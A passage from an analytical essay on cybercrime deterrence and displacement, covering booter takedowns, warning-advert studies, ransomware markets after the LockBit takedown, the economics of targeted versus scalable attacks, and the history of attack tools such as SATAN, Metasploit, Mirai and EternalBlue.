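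Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters to make customers distrust all booters. Anyone who registered saw a warning instead of getting an attack, and officers visited a few of them at home. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but traffic faded quickly after the first weeks. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found that users feared arrest more than they had five years earlier and were much less likely to believe that booting was legal. Total attacks still recovered, perhaps because HackForums users were no longer the booters' main customers.

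### Warnings to people who have not attacked yet

The cheapest measure was an advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google adverts that told young people in the UK who searched for a booter that these attacks were illegal. The message reached them as they were thinking of buying an attack.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American victims, which had been rising together. In 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the advert campaign the American slope rose to 6.8 while the British slope fell to −0.1, so growth stopped only in Britain. British growth resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Existing customers had no need to search for a booter and would seldom have seen an advert, so the most likely explanation is that fewer new people started using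 booters.

Google displayed the adverts about 12,700 times in the first month, and only 517 people clicked on one. If the campaign worked, most of its effect must have come from people seeing a police message at the top of their search results, or from the NCA's other work in the same period, which included visiting young people at home and running workshops.

Later campaigns give less reason to think that online adverts reduce attacks. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) studied seven campaigns run in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. It compared the change in attacks in a country that ran adverts with the change over the same weeks in similar countries that did not (a method called difference-in-differences). Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other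 five changes were not statistically significant.

The study could have missed a real effect of moderate size. In Denmark attacks fell by 27%, but this estimate was too uncertain to count as significant. In one booter's records, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands, so many attackers may never have seen an advert. Some of the adverts appealed to fairness among gamers, while the British ones had all warned about the law. But Moneva and Leukfeldt used data from the same decoys as the British study, and suggest that the original finding may not have been robust. The British evidence comes from one country in one period, so the adverts remain a cheap and promising idea without reliable proof that they work.

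Experiments with warning banners test the same idea on people who are already breaking in. David Maimon and other criminologists set up decoy computers for hackers to enter. Some intruders saw a message saying that unauthorised access was a crime, and others saw no warning. According to Moneva and Leukfeldt's summary, the banners did not reduce the number of intrusions or make intruders less likely to return, but appear to have shortened their visits. Shorter visits may do less damage, so the banners could be useful even if they prevent no crime.

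Critics object that the researchers could not tell people from automated programs. A warning banner cannot deter a program that tries thousands of passwords and logs in when one works, so if many of the visits came from such programs, they would hide any effect on people. In a separate experiment with ordinary internet users, some warnings halved the number who went on to a "barely legal" pornography site. Most of those people had probably not decided to commit a crime, which may be why a warning could still change their minds.

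### Attacks can move to countries with weaker enforcement

Booter studies track crime as it moves between websites, and comparisons between countries can show whether it also moves across borders. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, examined denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. During those years, 23 of the countries were enforcing the Budapest Convention, the treaty on computer crime. They measured victims per internet-connected computer in each country, and controlled for permanent differences between countries, events that affected every country on the same day, and each country's own trend over time.

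Enforcing the convention was associated with at least 11.8% fewer victims on average. Hui's university, HKUST (2017), reports that the fall reached 68.7% in countries that accepted the whole convention. Countries that had opted out of parts of it, such as preserving computer data for foreign police, saw no decline. This is some of the best evidence that attackers care about the chance of being traced, because the convention mainly made investigations easier and did not set longer sentences.

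The effect took time to appear. In 2004 the enforcing countries had about 28% more victims than the model would otherwise predict, and in 2005 there was no clear difference. By 2008 they had about 34% fewer. Police may have needed time to learn to use the treaty, or attackers may have needed time to notice it. Alternatively, the same governments may have been improving their computer security in those years, which would also have reduced the number of victims.

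Some attacks moved instead of stopping. HKUST reports that the number of victims rose in countries outside the convention, so some of the measured benefit to members could be displacement rather than a worldwide reduction in attacks. Suppose a member and a non-member each suffer 100 attacks, and ten attacks then move from the member to the non-member. The member now has 90 and the non-member 110, so a comparison finds 18% fewer attacks in the member country, even though the total is still 200.

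Earlier studies looked at where attacks came from. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, covered 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the convention cut attacks originating in a country by 16% to 25%. Counting attacks by origin comes closer to measuring deterrence, although attackers can disguise where an attack comes from.

Png and Wang (2007) borrowed a method that economists use to measure how news affects share prices. They predicted the daily number of attacks from the unemployment rate and the number of newly published vulnerabilities, then treated any difference between the predicted and actual numbers after a government enforcement action as the effect of that action. Png, Wang and Wang used the same approach in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* and found that enforcement substantially increased attacks from other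 countries. They also found more attacks when American unemployment was high, as we would expect if attackers weigh what they gain from an attack against what they give up.

Conversations among hackers show how displacement happens. Hui and colleagues collected posts from a hacker forum between 2008 and 2011. Some users asked how long a prison sentence they risked, and others replied that nobody ever gets caught. Several advised routing attacks through a country whose government would not share records with the victim's police. These posts show that knowing the law can lead a person to take precautions instead of giving up, but the researchers picked them out, so they can't be used to estimate how common each attitude was.

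### From teenage customers to professional criminals

Booter customers are unusually easy to discourage. Most are young, buy a few attacks and lose interest. Many also believed that booting was legal, and Collier and colleagues think the British adverts worked by correcting this belief more than by making people weigh the risk of punishment. Ransomware gangs already know that extortion is a crime, so they would learn nothing new from an advert.

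The customers also did little to hide their identities. Only about 2% of visits to the web addresses seized in 2022 and 2023 came through a public proxy, which conceals the user's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. By contrast, a study that Vu and colleagues cite found that more than 60% of transactions at a service for disguising the origin of bitcoin came through anonymous connections. Police have to identify people before they can warn or visit them, which is much harder with criminals who take such precautions.

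Professionals also have more to lose by stopping. A booter customer gives up a way of annoying other players, but the operators of vDOS reportedly earned more than $600,000 in two years. Online drug markets, where people also make a living, recovered from police action too. After Operation Onymous, a large 2014 police action against them, the number of active dealers fell for about two months, with no lasting effect on trade. Isak Ladegaard, a sociologist whose work Collier and colleagues discuss, found that revenue on such markets appeared to rise after a heavily publicised sentence. The ransomware gang LockBit reappeared a week after police disrupted it in 2024.

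Incapacitation is more likely than warnings to work on professionals too, because it does not depend on what they believe or fear. Its effect depends on how easily they can replace what they lose. When PayPal closed accounts that took payments for booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to bitcoin. A professional who already takes bitcoin would not have been affected. Vu and colleagues write that it would be a significant success if police made booters too unreliable for ordinary customers and left these attacks to skilled individuals. That success would last only as long as the skill remained hard to acquire.

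## Why have so few people carried out serious attacks?

In 2014 Troels Oerting, who led Europol's cybercrime centre, estimated that only "around 100" people were behind cybercrime worldwide. He meant the good programmers who write malicious software, most of them in the Russian-speaking world (BBC, *Only 100 cybercrime brains worldwide says Europol boss*). The police knew roughly who they were, and he expected the rest of the business to collapse without them. Oerting did not say how he reached this estimate, and he thought the number would grow.

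He also said that it was easy to become a cybercriminal, because anyone could download the programs they wanted to use. Both claims can be true, because a few people make the tools and many others use them. In what researchers call cybercrime as a service, sellers provide or rent out attack tools, access and support to customers who lack the skill to make their own. A shortage of toolmakers therefore does not necessarily mean a shortage of attackers.

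### Counting the attackers

The best count of attackers comes from the ransomware gang LockBit, because police got inside its computer systems. LockBit wrote the ransomware and rented it to affiliates, who carried out the attacks. Before police took over its servers in February 2024, LockBit accounted for 20–30% of the victims that ransomware gangs named on their websites, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026).

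The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) counts 194 affiliates of LockBit, then the world's largest ransomware operation. Of these, 148 prepared at least one attack and 119 negotiated with a victim, but 39 of the negotiators appear never to have received a ransom. About 80 affiliates made money, while the other 114 (59%), including the 75 who never negotiated, had paid thousands to join and apparently earned nothing.

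If other gangs had as many affiliates per victim as LockBit, there were roughly 650 to 970 affiliates worldwide, of whom 270 to 400 earned anything. The true numbers were probably lower, because some affiliates work for several gangs and LockBit's 194 affiliates were not all active at once. Even so, LockBit had no trouble finding people willing to attack, but most of them could not make money from an attack, even with professional tools.

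LockBit's records also cast doubt on how far gangs restrain themselves. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, unlocked the hospital's files for free and said it had expelled the attacker. The National Crime Agency found that the affiliate had stayed and gone on to prepare 127 attacks and negotiate with 50 victims.

Leading cybercriminals are also concentrated in a few countries. For *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (2024), Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues asked 92 investigators and intelligence specialists to name the countries that were the main sources of five kinds of profit-driven cybercrime. The experts rated each country they named from 1 to 10 for the impact of its crimes and for the professionalism and technical skill of its offenders. A country's score for each kind of crime is its average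 rating, times the share of experts who named it, times ten. For example, a country named by half the experts, with an average rating of 8, scores 40.

Russia scored 58 in the combined index, Ukraine 36, China 28 and the United States 25. Those four countries, along with Nigeria and Romania, were in the top ten for every kind of crime. Scores fell quickly down the list, and Moldova, in fifteenth place, scored less than 3. The index reflects where experts believe the most important criminals live, and does not estimate how many there are. Most of the experts were European or North American, and only three were from South America.

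A worldwide shortage of talent would not explain this ranking, since India has millions of programmers but scored only 6. Differences in policing, corruption and the job market seem more likely causes, but Bruce and colleagues leave those for future research. Countries also specialise. Nigeria scored 52 for scams and 8 for technical products and services, while Russia scored 22 and 82 respectively.

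Crime can depend on a few suppliers who are not hackers. In research published in 2011, a team ordered pills, fake watches and pirated software from websites advertised in spam, then traced the payments. Thirteen banks handled the 76 orders for which the team received payment records. Three banks served the websites advertised in more than 95% of the spam in the study. A spammer could buy a new web address for under a dollar, but the team found no payment company willing to set up a new card-payment account in less than five days.

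This concentration made the trade easy to disrupt. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that one software company went after the bank accounts of people selling pirated programs so quickly that it "virtually shut down the market" overnight. Cutting off the banks worked much better than closing websites. But by 2016, new middlemen had made a business of replacing the banks, offering card payments designed to survive complaints, according to *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016).

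### Ransomware after the LockBit takedown

Operation Cronos, the police action against the LockBit ransomware gang in February 2024, badly damaged the gang. By May its active affiliates had dropped to 69, and its monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%. The gang launched new software in September 2025 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of only about $500. It named 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, ranking it fourth among ransomware gangs. By the third quarter it had fallen out of the top ten, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*.

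Other gangs more than made up for the loss. The table combines Check Point's counts from Check Point Research, *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* and Pogorelec.

| Quarter | Victims named by gangs | Active gangs | Share of victims claimed by the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% |
| January–March 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% |
| April–June 2026 | 2,139 | 91 | 58% |
| July–September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

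The latest quarterly total is a record, nearly three times the total for the quarter of the takedown. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that a separate count by the research firm Comparitech also reached a record in the latest quarter, with 2,627 attacks. The number of gangs is less certain. Another security company, Black Kite, counted 146 active groups in June, according to *Ransomware in 2026* (Help Net Security, 2026), while Check Point counted 91 for the same quarter.

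These counts may overstate the growth in attacks. Gangs name victims mainly to put pressure on those who have not paid, so more names appear when more victims refuse. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies and name everyone who does not pay. If the share that pays falls from half to a quarter, the number of names rises from 500 to 750, a 50% increase without any more attacks. Some gangs also repost old victims, as LockBit did after the takedown to look more active than it was.

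Victims have become less willing to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, previously estimated ransomware payments at about $1.25 billion for 2023. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) gives $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, though Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments. On the current figures, payments fell by 8% in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by 50%, so gangs collected about 39% less per claimed attack.

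TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 79% in 2022 to 63% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. The 2025 drop is so steep that it may partly reflect changes in how completely each year's victims and payments were known. But the low level is consistent with data from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion. Its *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the cases the company handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment.

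Operation Cronos may have reduced ransom payments without deterring any criminals. Police revealed that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims had paid, and that its unlocking tools often failed. Victims who learn this have less reason to pay any gang. Better backups and security also helped victims refuse, and nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed.

### Scarce talent or a market that refills?

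If skilled attackers were scarce, removing the largest gang should have left a lasting gap. The record number of victims in 2026 suggests that it did not. But Operation Cronos was a poor test of Oerting's prediction, because it took away the gang's servers and brand while leaving most of its people free. According to Check Point Research, affiliates usually scatter after a police action and join the gangs that escaped it.

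Experienced criminals can form new gangs, as the history of a gang called The Gentlemen shows. Its founder had worked with LockBit and at least two other gangs before joining Qilin, the largest gang of early 2026, then left in a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission. The new gang began naming victims in September 2025 and was a close second to Qilin a year later. It started with access to about 14,700 firewalls that its operators had already broken into. If this is typical, the number of gangs can grow without an increase in the number of skilled people.

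Most new gangs also achieve little. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* tracked 85 gangs, 47 of which named fewer than ten victims each that quarter. In early 2026, the Qilin gang named more victims than the 50 smallest gangs combined.

Later figures are harder to explain with a fixed core of experts. In the third quarter of 2026, 42 gangs named their first known victims, and gangs outside the top ten claimed more than half of all victims for the first time. Police in Spain and Germany broke up another gang, KillSec, and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16. Some of the 42 may be experienced criminals using new names, but the field now clearly depends less on a few large organisations.

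Prices also suggest that people who can break into companies are not becoming scarcer. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into companies and sell the access to ransomware gangs. The average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that Chainalysis obtained from the security firm Darkweb IQ. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation and a glut of stolen passwords. However, access that gives full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium, so the harder skills remain scarce.

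The evidence suggests that a small group of people can run an entire operation, while a larger, replaceable group can do parts of it. Arresting members of the first group could have a large effect, but police have rarely been able to try. In January 2026, INTERPOL put the operator of a gang called Devman on its wanted list. All three of the gang's websites were offline by early February, and its victims fell from 82 in one quarter to 25 in the next. The gang was small enough to depend on one man, though it may have been failing anyway.

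### Why attackers leave most easy targets alone

Serious attacks are rare partly because there are few attackers, and partly because those attackers ignore most of the people they could harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft, argues that people expect more attacks because they are mistaken about what attackers look for.

Security advice often assumes that an attacker will find the weakest link. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to get into one particular company and can try every door. Someone who attacks a million strangers faces the average of their defences instead. The profit is

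profit = *N* × *s* × *g* − *C*

where *N* is the number of people attacked, *s* is the share of attacks that succeed, *g* is the average gain from a success and *C* is the total cost.

It does not pay to break into bank accounts by finding out the names of people's dogs, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose finding each name takes ten minutes of work, worth $2, one person in a hundred uses their dog's name to protect a bank account, and a successful theft brings in $100 on average after the bank has reversed some of the transfers. Attacking a million people would then bring in 1,000,000 × 0.01 × $100 = $1 million but cost $2 million.

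The 10,000 people with weak accounts stay unharmed, even though each would be worth robbing individually, because the attacker cannot identify them without researching everyone else as well. Careless people are therefore safer than their own precautions would make them, since having to research the careful people too makes the whole attack unprofitable.

An attack can also become unprofitable because too many criminals try it. If an attack costs $3,000 to carry out and brings in $10,000 in total, a single attacker makes $7,000. If five attackers go after the same accounts, they bring in an average of $2,000 each and lose an average of $1,000. Criminals will also pass up a profitable attack if they can earn more from a different one in the same time.

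### Targeted and scalable attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley distinguishes targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim, from scalable attacks, which take almost no extra effort for each additional victim. Researching a company's finance director and then telephoning her is a targeted attack, while sending the same phishing email to a million people is a scalable one.

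The difference in cost has a large effect on whom it pays to attack, as these invented figures show.

| | Scalable attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attacked | 1,000,000 | 400 |
| Cost per person | $0.001 | $50 |
| Total cost | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Success rate | 0.01% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 20 |
| Gain per success needed to break even | $10 | $1,000 |

The targeted attack works 500 times as often, but each success has to bring in 100 times as much to break even. The break-even gain is the cost per person attacked divided by the success rate. Cheap AI labour matters to this argument because it would reduce the cost of effort, and the break-even gain would fall in proportion.

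If attacking each person costs $50, the attacker needs victims who are worth much more than average and whose value is visible in advance. Wealth meets both conditions, since a few people own a large share of it and many of them are easy to identify. But because wealth is so concentrated, most people have less than the average and are not worth attacking individually. Herley concludes that most people never encounter most kinds of attack, however weak their security is.

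Ransomware gangs choose victims as Herley's argument predicts. They concentrate on companies, which have more money than individuals and publish a lot about themselves. In Coveware's cases from the third quarter of 2026, about one victim in five paid, and the average payment was about $1 million. Attackers could therefore expect about $200,000 per victim, enough to justify weeks of work. However, companies that hire Coveware are probably larger than the typical victim.

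The same gangs are now pursuing senior partners at American law firms. They get each partner's email address, direct phone number and practice area from the firm's website, then persuade the partner by phone to give them access to his or her computer. Coveware notes that these attacks use no sophisticated hacking. They take human time, but the gangs find that worthwhile because the firms are rich and have secrets to protect.

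Herley and Florêncio offer an explanation for what internet users had experienced, but did not test it by observing attackers' accounts. It also applies only to people who attack for money.

### Most known vulnerabilities went unused

Before AI, attackers exploited only a small share of publicly known software flaws. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of attacks on about 5.5% of some 76,000 vulnerabilities published from 2009 to 2018. Other estimates from those years range from about 1% to 15%, depending on which software researchers studied and how they detected attacks. All of these estimates leave out undetected attacks, and covert government spying is especially hard to detect.

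Some of the other 95% would have been useful to attackers. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that most of the work on an exploit comes at the start, in writing one that works reliably. A criminal who already has a working exploit for a popular program gains little from a second. If the first works on 60% of computers and the second on 65%, but 55% are open to both, the second lets the attacker reach only another 10% of computers.

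The unused vulnerabilities therefore reflect attackers' limited need for exploits more than a limited ability to write them. When software makers fix a flaw that criminals rely on, the criminals can switch to one they had ignored. The low share of vulnerabilities exploited protected people mainly because switching took skilled work.

### How a type of computer crime grows and saturates

A profitable attack still has to become a business before it can harm large numbers of people. Ross Anderson of Cambridge and his co-authors described this process in six stages, which *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) summarises. Ransomware illustrates each stage.

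1. Certain preconditions have to exist. Ransomware needed companies that could not work without their data, and a way to pay a stranger abroad, which bitcoin provided.
2. Newcomers have to overcome barriers to entry, such as learning to write the software and break into a network.
3. Criminals compete to find a way to grow. Ransomware gangs did it by renting their software to affiliates.
4. Bottlenecks slow the growth. Somebody has to negotiate with each victim and launder the money.
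5. Defenders have to be absent or ineffective. Many gangs work from countries that do not arrest them, and many victims had no usable backups.
6. Growth eventually saturates, as gangs compete for the same victims and more victims refuse to pay.

Criminal businesses are often limited by work that has little to do with hacking. Hughes and colleagues argue that many struggle to grow because they cannot automate the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers. The police, banks and internet companies make this work harder. Collier and colleagues found the same in the booter market, where the people who quit after the 2018 seizures were tired of looking after servers.

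Ransomware victims will pay only if they expect to get their files back, so large gangs spend money on unlocking tools that work. A smaller gang, Obscura, released ransomware with a bug that permanently destroys any file larger than a gigabyte, so its victims cannot recover those files by paying. Another gang, DragonForce, offers affiliates a service that searches large collections of stolen data for the most damaging documents, which would otherwise take many hours of reading.

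Gangs can also remove one bottleneck and create another. The Silent Ransom Group largely gave up locking files, which is slow and laborious, and now mostly steals data and demands money to keep it secret. This makes attacks quicker, but a company whose computers still work has less reason to pay. A 2026 leak of the gang's internal messages identified several victims who had paid for secrecy. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler methods with more predictable results.

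The six stages help explain why a powerful new tool may lead to fewer crimes than expected. A tool that lowers the barrier to entry does not help a criminal who cannot launder money, and the market saturates sooner as more criminals compete. But the account does not specify the level at which growth stops. Ransomware payments have levelled off since 2024 while the number of claimed victims has kept rising, so income from a crime can stop growing even as the crime does more harm each year.

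### Newcomers learn from other criminals

Hughes and colleagues recount that in the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into company and government networks. When the World Wide Web brought in many more people, the groups came to resemble a craft with masters and apprentices. Beginners, known as script kiddies or "skids", ran tools made by others without understanding them, and some gradually learned to make their own.

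The tools were hard to use, so sellers began helping customers set them up. Later they found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell the result. Customers can now buy each part of a crime from a different specialist. This lets people attack without much skill, but it also gives them less reason to learn.

Hughes and colleagues draw on more than 100 million messages from criminal forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They find that new members value the friendships and the hacker identity as much as the technical knowledge. If so, good instructions alone do not turn many people into criminals. Beginners also need encouragement, partners and a reputation that persuades others to do business with them, and they get these by spending time with people who already have them.

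The police can take advantage of newcomers' dependence on a community by infiltrating a forum or persuading its owner to close part of it. However, people who learn alone and tell nobody leave no messages for researchers to read, so forum records could exaggerate this dependence.

Hughes and colleagues also write that new kinds of vulnerability and exploit rarely come from criminal communities. Most come from universities, security companies and government agencies, which have the money and equipment for research. Criminals are better at adapting others' discoveries and making money from them. For much of the history of computer crime, then, the people most capable of inventing a devastating attack had legal jobs or worked for a state.

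### Why governments hold back

Governments have the skill and money that criminals lack, and face no police. According to Martin's essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, the cost and the victim's likely response deter governments from highly destructive attacks.

This restraint differs from deterrence by criminal law because a government can face sanctions or a military attack without anyone being arrested or convicted. The victim only has to be confident enough about who was responsible to retaliate, which is a much lower standard than proof in court. A government is also easier to locate than a hacker using a stolen identity.

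States hold back from destruction far more than from spying or theft. They break into each other's networks constantly, because governments have long tolerated espionage and rarely go to war over it. North Korea also steals to raise money, and has less to lose from further sanctions than a country that depends on trade. The experts surveyed for the World Cybercrime Index ranked North Korea third for attacks and extortion, even though Bruce and colleagues had asked them to leave out hackers who work for states.

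Restraint can also break down when countries are already in conflict. In December 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. A government may also misjudge how far an attack will spread. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but the program spread far beyond it.

Criminals sometimes have to consider a government's response too. In May 2021 a ransomware attack by a gang called DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the American east coast. The gang said it only wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. Within about a week, under pressure from the United States, it announced it was closing, and American investigators later recovered $2.3 million of the ransom. Two months later, security researchers linked DarkSide to a new gang, BlackMatter,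 which promised not to attack pipelines.

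## What happened when attack tools became free and easy to use?

If a shortage of skill limits attacks, tools that replace skill should lead to more attacks. Programmers have released such tools many times since the 1990s, so we can check this prediction against the record.

In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier (2026), in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, calls this partly bravado but uses it to illustrate that serious damage once took skill. Script kiddies, who attack with other people's tools, didn't need that skill. Schneier argues that the number of potential attackers grew as these tools spread, and that people who can attack without having the skill are also less restrained. Doctors know how to poison people but very rarely do it, partly because their long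 training also teaches ethics, while someone who downloads a tool gets no such training.

### From script kiddies to customers

The best-known script kiddie was Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from Montreal who called himself Mafiaboy. In February 2000 he took Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and CNN offline within a few days, using a denial-of-service program that someone else had written. The research firm Yankee Group put the cost at $1.2 billion, though most of that was a fall in the companies' market value. Calce could use the program without knowing how to avoid getting caught. He boasted about the attacks in chat rooms, police arrested him in April, and a court later sentenced him to eight months in youth custody.

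Later, attackers could use booters and similar services instead of running a tool themselves. Hughes and colleagues describe criminal businesses that automated most of the work and hired low-paid staff with almost no technical skill to run the tools. Most cybercrime now uses ready-made code, templates and services.

Reports of attacks multiplied while these tools were spreading. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a response team that the US government set up after the Morris worm, received 2,134 incident reports in 1997 and 137,529 in 2003, according to CDRinfo's *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004* (2004). It then stopped publishing the count, because automated tools had made attacks so common that the count was of little use. But far more people were online by 2003, and Datamation reported that CERT/CC attributed the 2001 jump largely to greater awareness of what counts as an incident. The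 effect of a particular tool is easier to judge, because attacks before and after its release date can be compared.

### SATAN, 1995

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, to help administrators find weaknesses in their own systems. The user entered a network's address and clicked a button, and the program listed known weaknesses in the computers it reached. It did not break into them, and it offered a tutorial on each problem, according to Venema's *satan* (1995), a post that distributed the code. Farmer and Venema planned to release it to selected experts in February, major sites in March and everyone on 5 April, according to *Satan-where to find it*.

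SATAN's release caused alarm because criminals could run the same scan. The Oakland Tribune compared it to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5000 addresses", in a line O'Reilly later quoted. CERT/CC's advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), was based on a test version and came out two days before the release. In *A Look at SATAN*, Fisher (1995) wrote for the US Energy Department's response team that any system's safety would depend on who ran SATAN on it first.

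Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) mocked these predictions in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* and pointed out that the internet was still there. Klaus sold a rival scanner, so he was not neutral, but he gave practical reasons why intruders would avoid SATAN. It needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time. It also needed a web browser and the programming language Perl, which an intruder might have to install on someone else's computer without the owner noticing.

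Klaus wondered whether CERT/CC had seen a dramatic increase in break-ins. Its annual count of reports rose by only 3%, from 2,340 in 1994 to 2,412 in 1995, while the number of computers on the internet roughly doubled. One report can cover a single site or thousands, so break-ins may have grown somewhat more than the count did, but there is no sign of the disaster that the newspapers expected.

SATAN gave defenders a free way to check their own systems and instructions for fixing the weaknesses it found. Fisher's team also wrote a program called Courtney, which warned administrators when someone scanned them with SATAN. Many sites did not use this help. In December 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and found serious weaknesses in nearly two-thirds. SATAN had been available for 20 months by then, so attackers had easy targets and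 a way to find them.

### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Metasploit, a free collection of exploits released in 2003 by the American security researcher HD Moore, can break into a computer as well as inspect it. The user picks an exploit and combines it with whatever code they want to run on the target. Similar commercial products already existed for customers who could afford them. Penetration testers adopted Metasploit because trying an exploit is a reliable way to find out whether it works on a system.

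In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) searched almost four years of records from decoy computers in 30 countries for criminal use of Metasploit. They ran Metasploit's exploits against a decoy in their laboratory and looked for the same traffic in the records. Attacks peaked within about a day of an exploit's release and had mostly stopped after two days. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier attribute these bursts to organised attackers who watch for new releases and already control many computers, because script kiddies would have picked up a new exploit gradually as word spread.

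The study's method partly explains why the attacks appear in bursts soon after each release. About 19,000 traffic patterns matched Metasploit at first, many by coincidence, and the researchers required most of those they kept to have their busiest day within five days of a release. An exploit that script kiddies adopted over several weeks would have failed that test. Another 80 patterns, kept without this requirement, showed similar bursts, but that is a small sample. The decoys also recorded only a few hundred attacking computers at the peak, across all releases combined, and would have missed anyone who used Metasploit against a chosen victim.

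Criminals have used Cobalt Strike for years. The American programmer Raphael Mudge launched it in 2012 for penetration testers who want to imitate an intruder already inside a network. It controls infected computers remotely and helps the user move from one to the next. Its seller vetted customers and charged thousands of dollars a year, but criminals removed the copy protection and shared the program. Ransomware gangs used it routinely by 2020, and the security company Proofpoint counted 161% more attacks with it that year than in 2019. Some criminals have since used AI penetration-testing tools as well.

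Because Cobalt Strike is a commercial product, its owner, Fortra, could sue over pirated copies. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and a healthcare security group won an American court order that let them shut down servers running those copies. In June 2024 the National Crime Agency led an international operation that took 593 internet addresses offline. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. But ransomware gangs named more victims over the same period, and they can switch to free alternatives such as Sliver.

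### The Mirai source code, 2016

Mirai is malware written by three young Americans. It spreads through internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. The infected devices form a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one person can direct at a target. In September 2016, a Mirai botnet hit journalist Brian Krebs's website with the largest denial-of-service attack reported until then.

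On 30 September one of the makers published the source code on HackForums. Collier and colleagues write that he apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Once anyone could download the code, having a copy was no longer evidence of having written it.

Three weeks later, someone used a Mirai botnet to attack Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Twitter, PayPal, Reddit or Netflix. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes how several hacking groups reused Mirai's code. In November, a variant that could also exploit a flaw in home routers caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom.

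eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* gives 200,000–300,000 infected devices at the end of September, 600,000 at the end of November and about 100,000 at the end of February 2017. The number at least doubled in the two months after the release, then fell below its starting level. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, since Mirai had spread quickly before the code was public. The fall is easier to understand when several groups are competing for the same badly protected devices, and restarting a device removes Mirai until someone infects it again.

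Mirai's makers pleaded guilty and helped investigators catch others. Each received five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and they had to pay $127,000 in compensation. But the police could not withdraw the code, and SecurityWeek reported that variants kept growing after the arrests. In 2025 a botnet called Aisuru, which drew on Mirai's code, launched an attack of 29.7 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of the one on Krebs.

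Mirai's code helped researchers recognise its traffic and measure how far it had spread. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) shows how to extract the password list and attack methods from a captured copy, so that defenders can tell variants apart. Mirai first relied on shared default passwords. California and the UK later banned these on new devices, but older devices can stay in use for years.

### EternalBlue, 2017

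The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed a hacking tool called EternalBlue for spying. It exploits a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and can take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, for reasons that are still unclear.

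North Korea used the EternalBlue exploit in WannaCry in May 2017, and Russia used it in NotPetya in June. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins limited its spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. Once the address existed, new copies shut themselves down.

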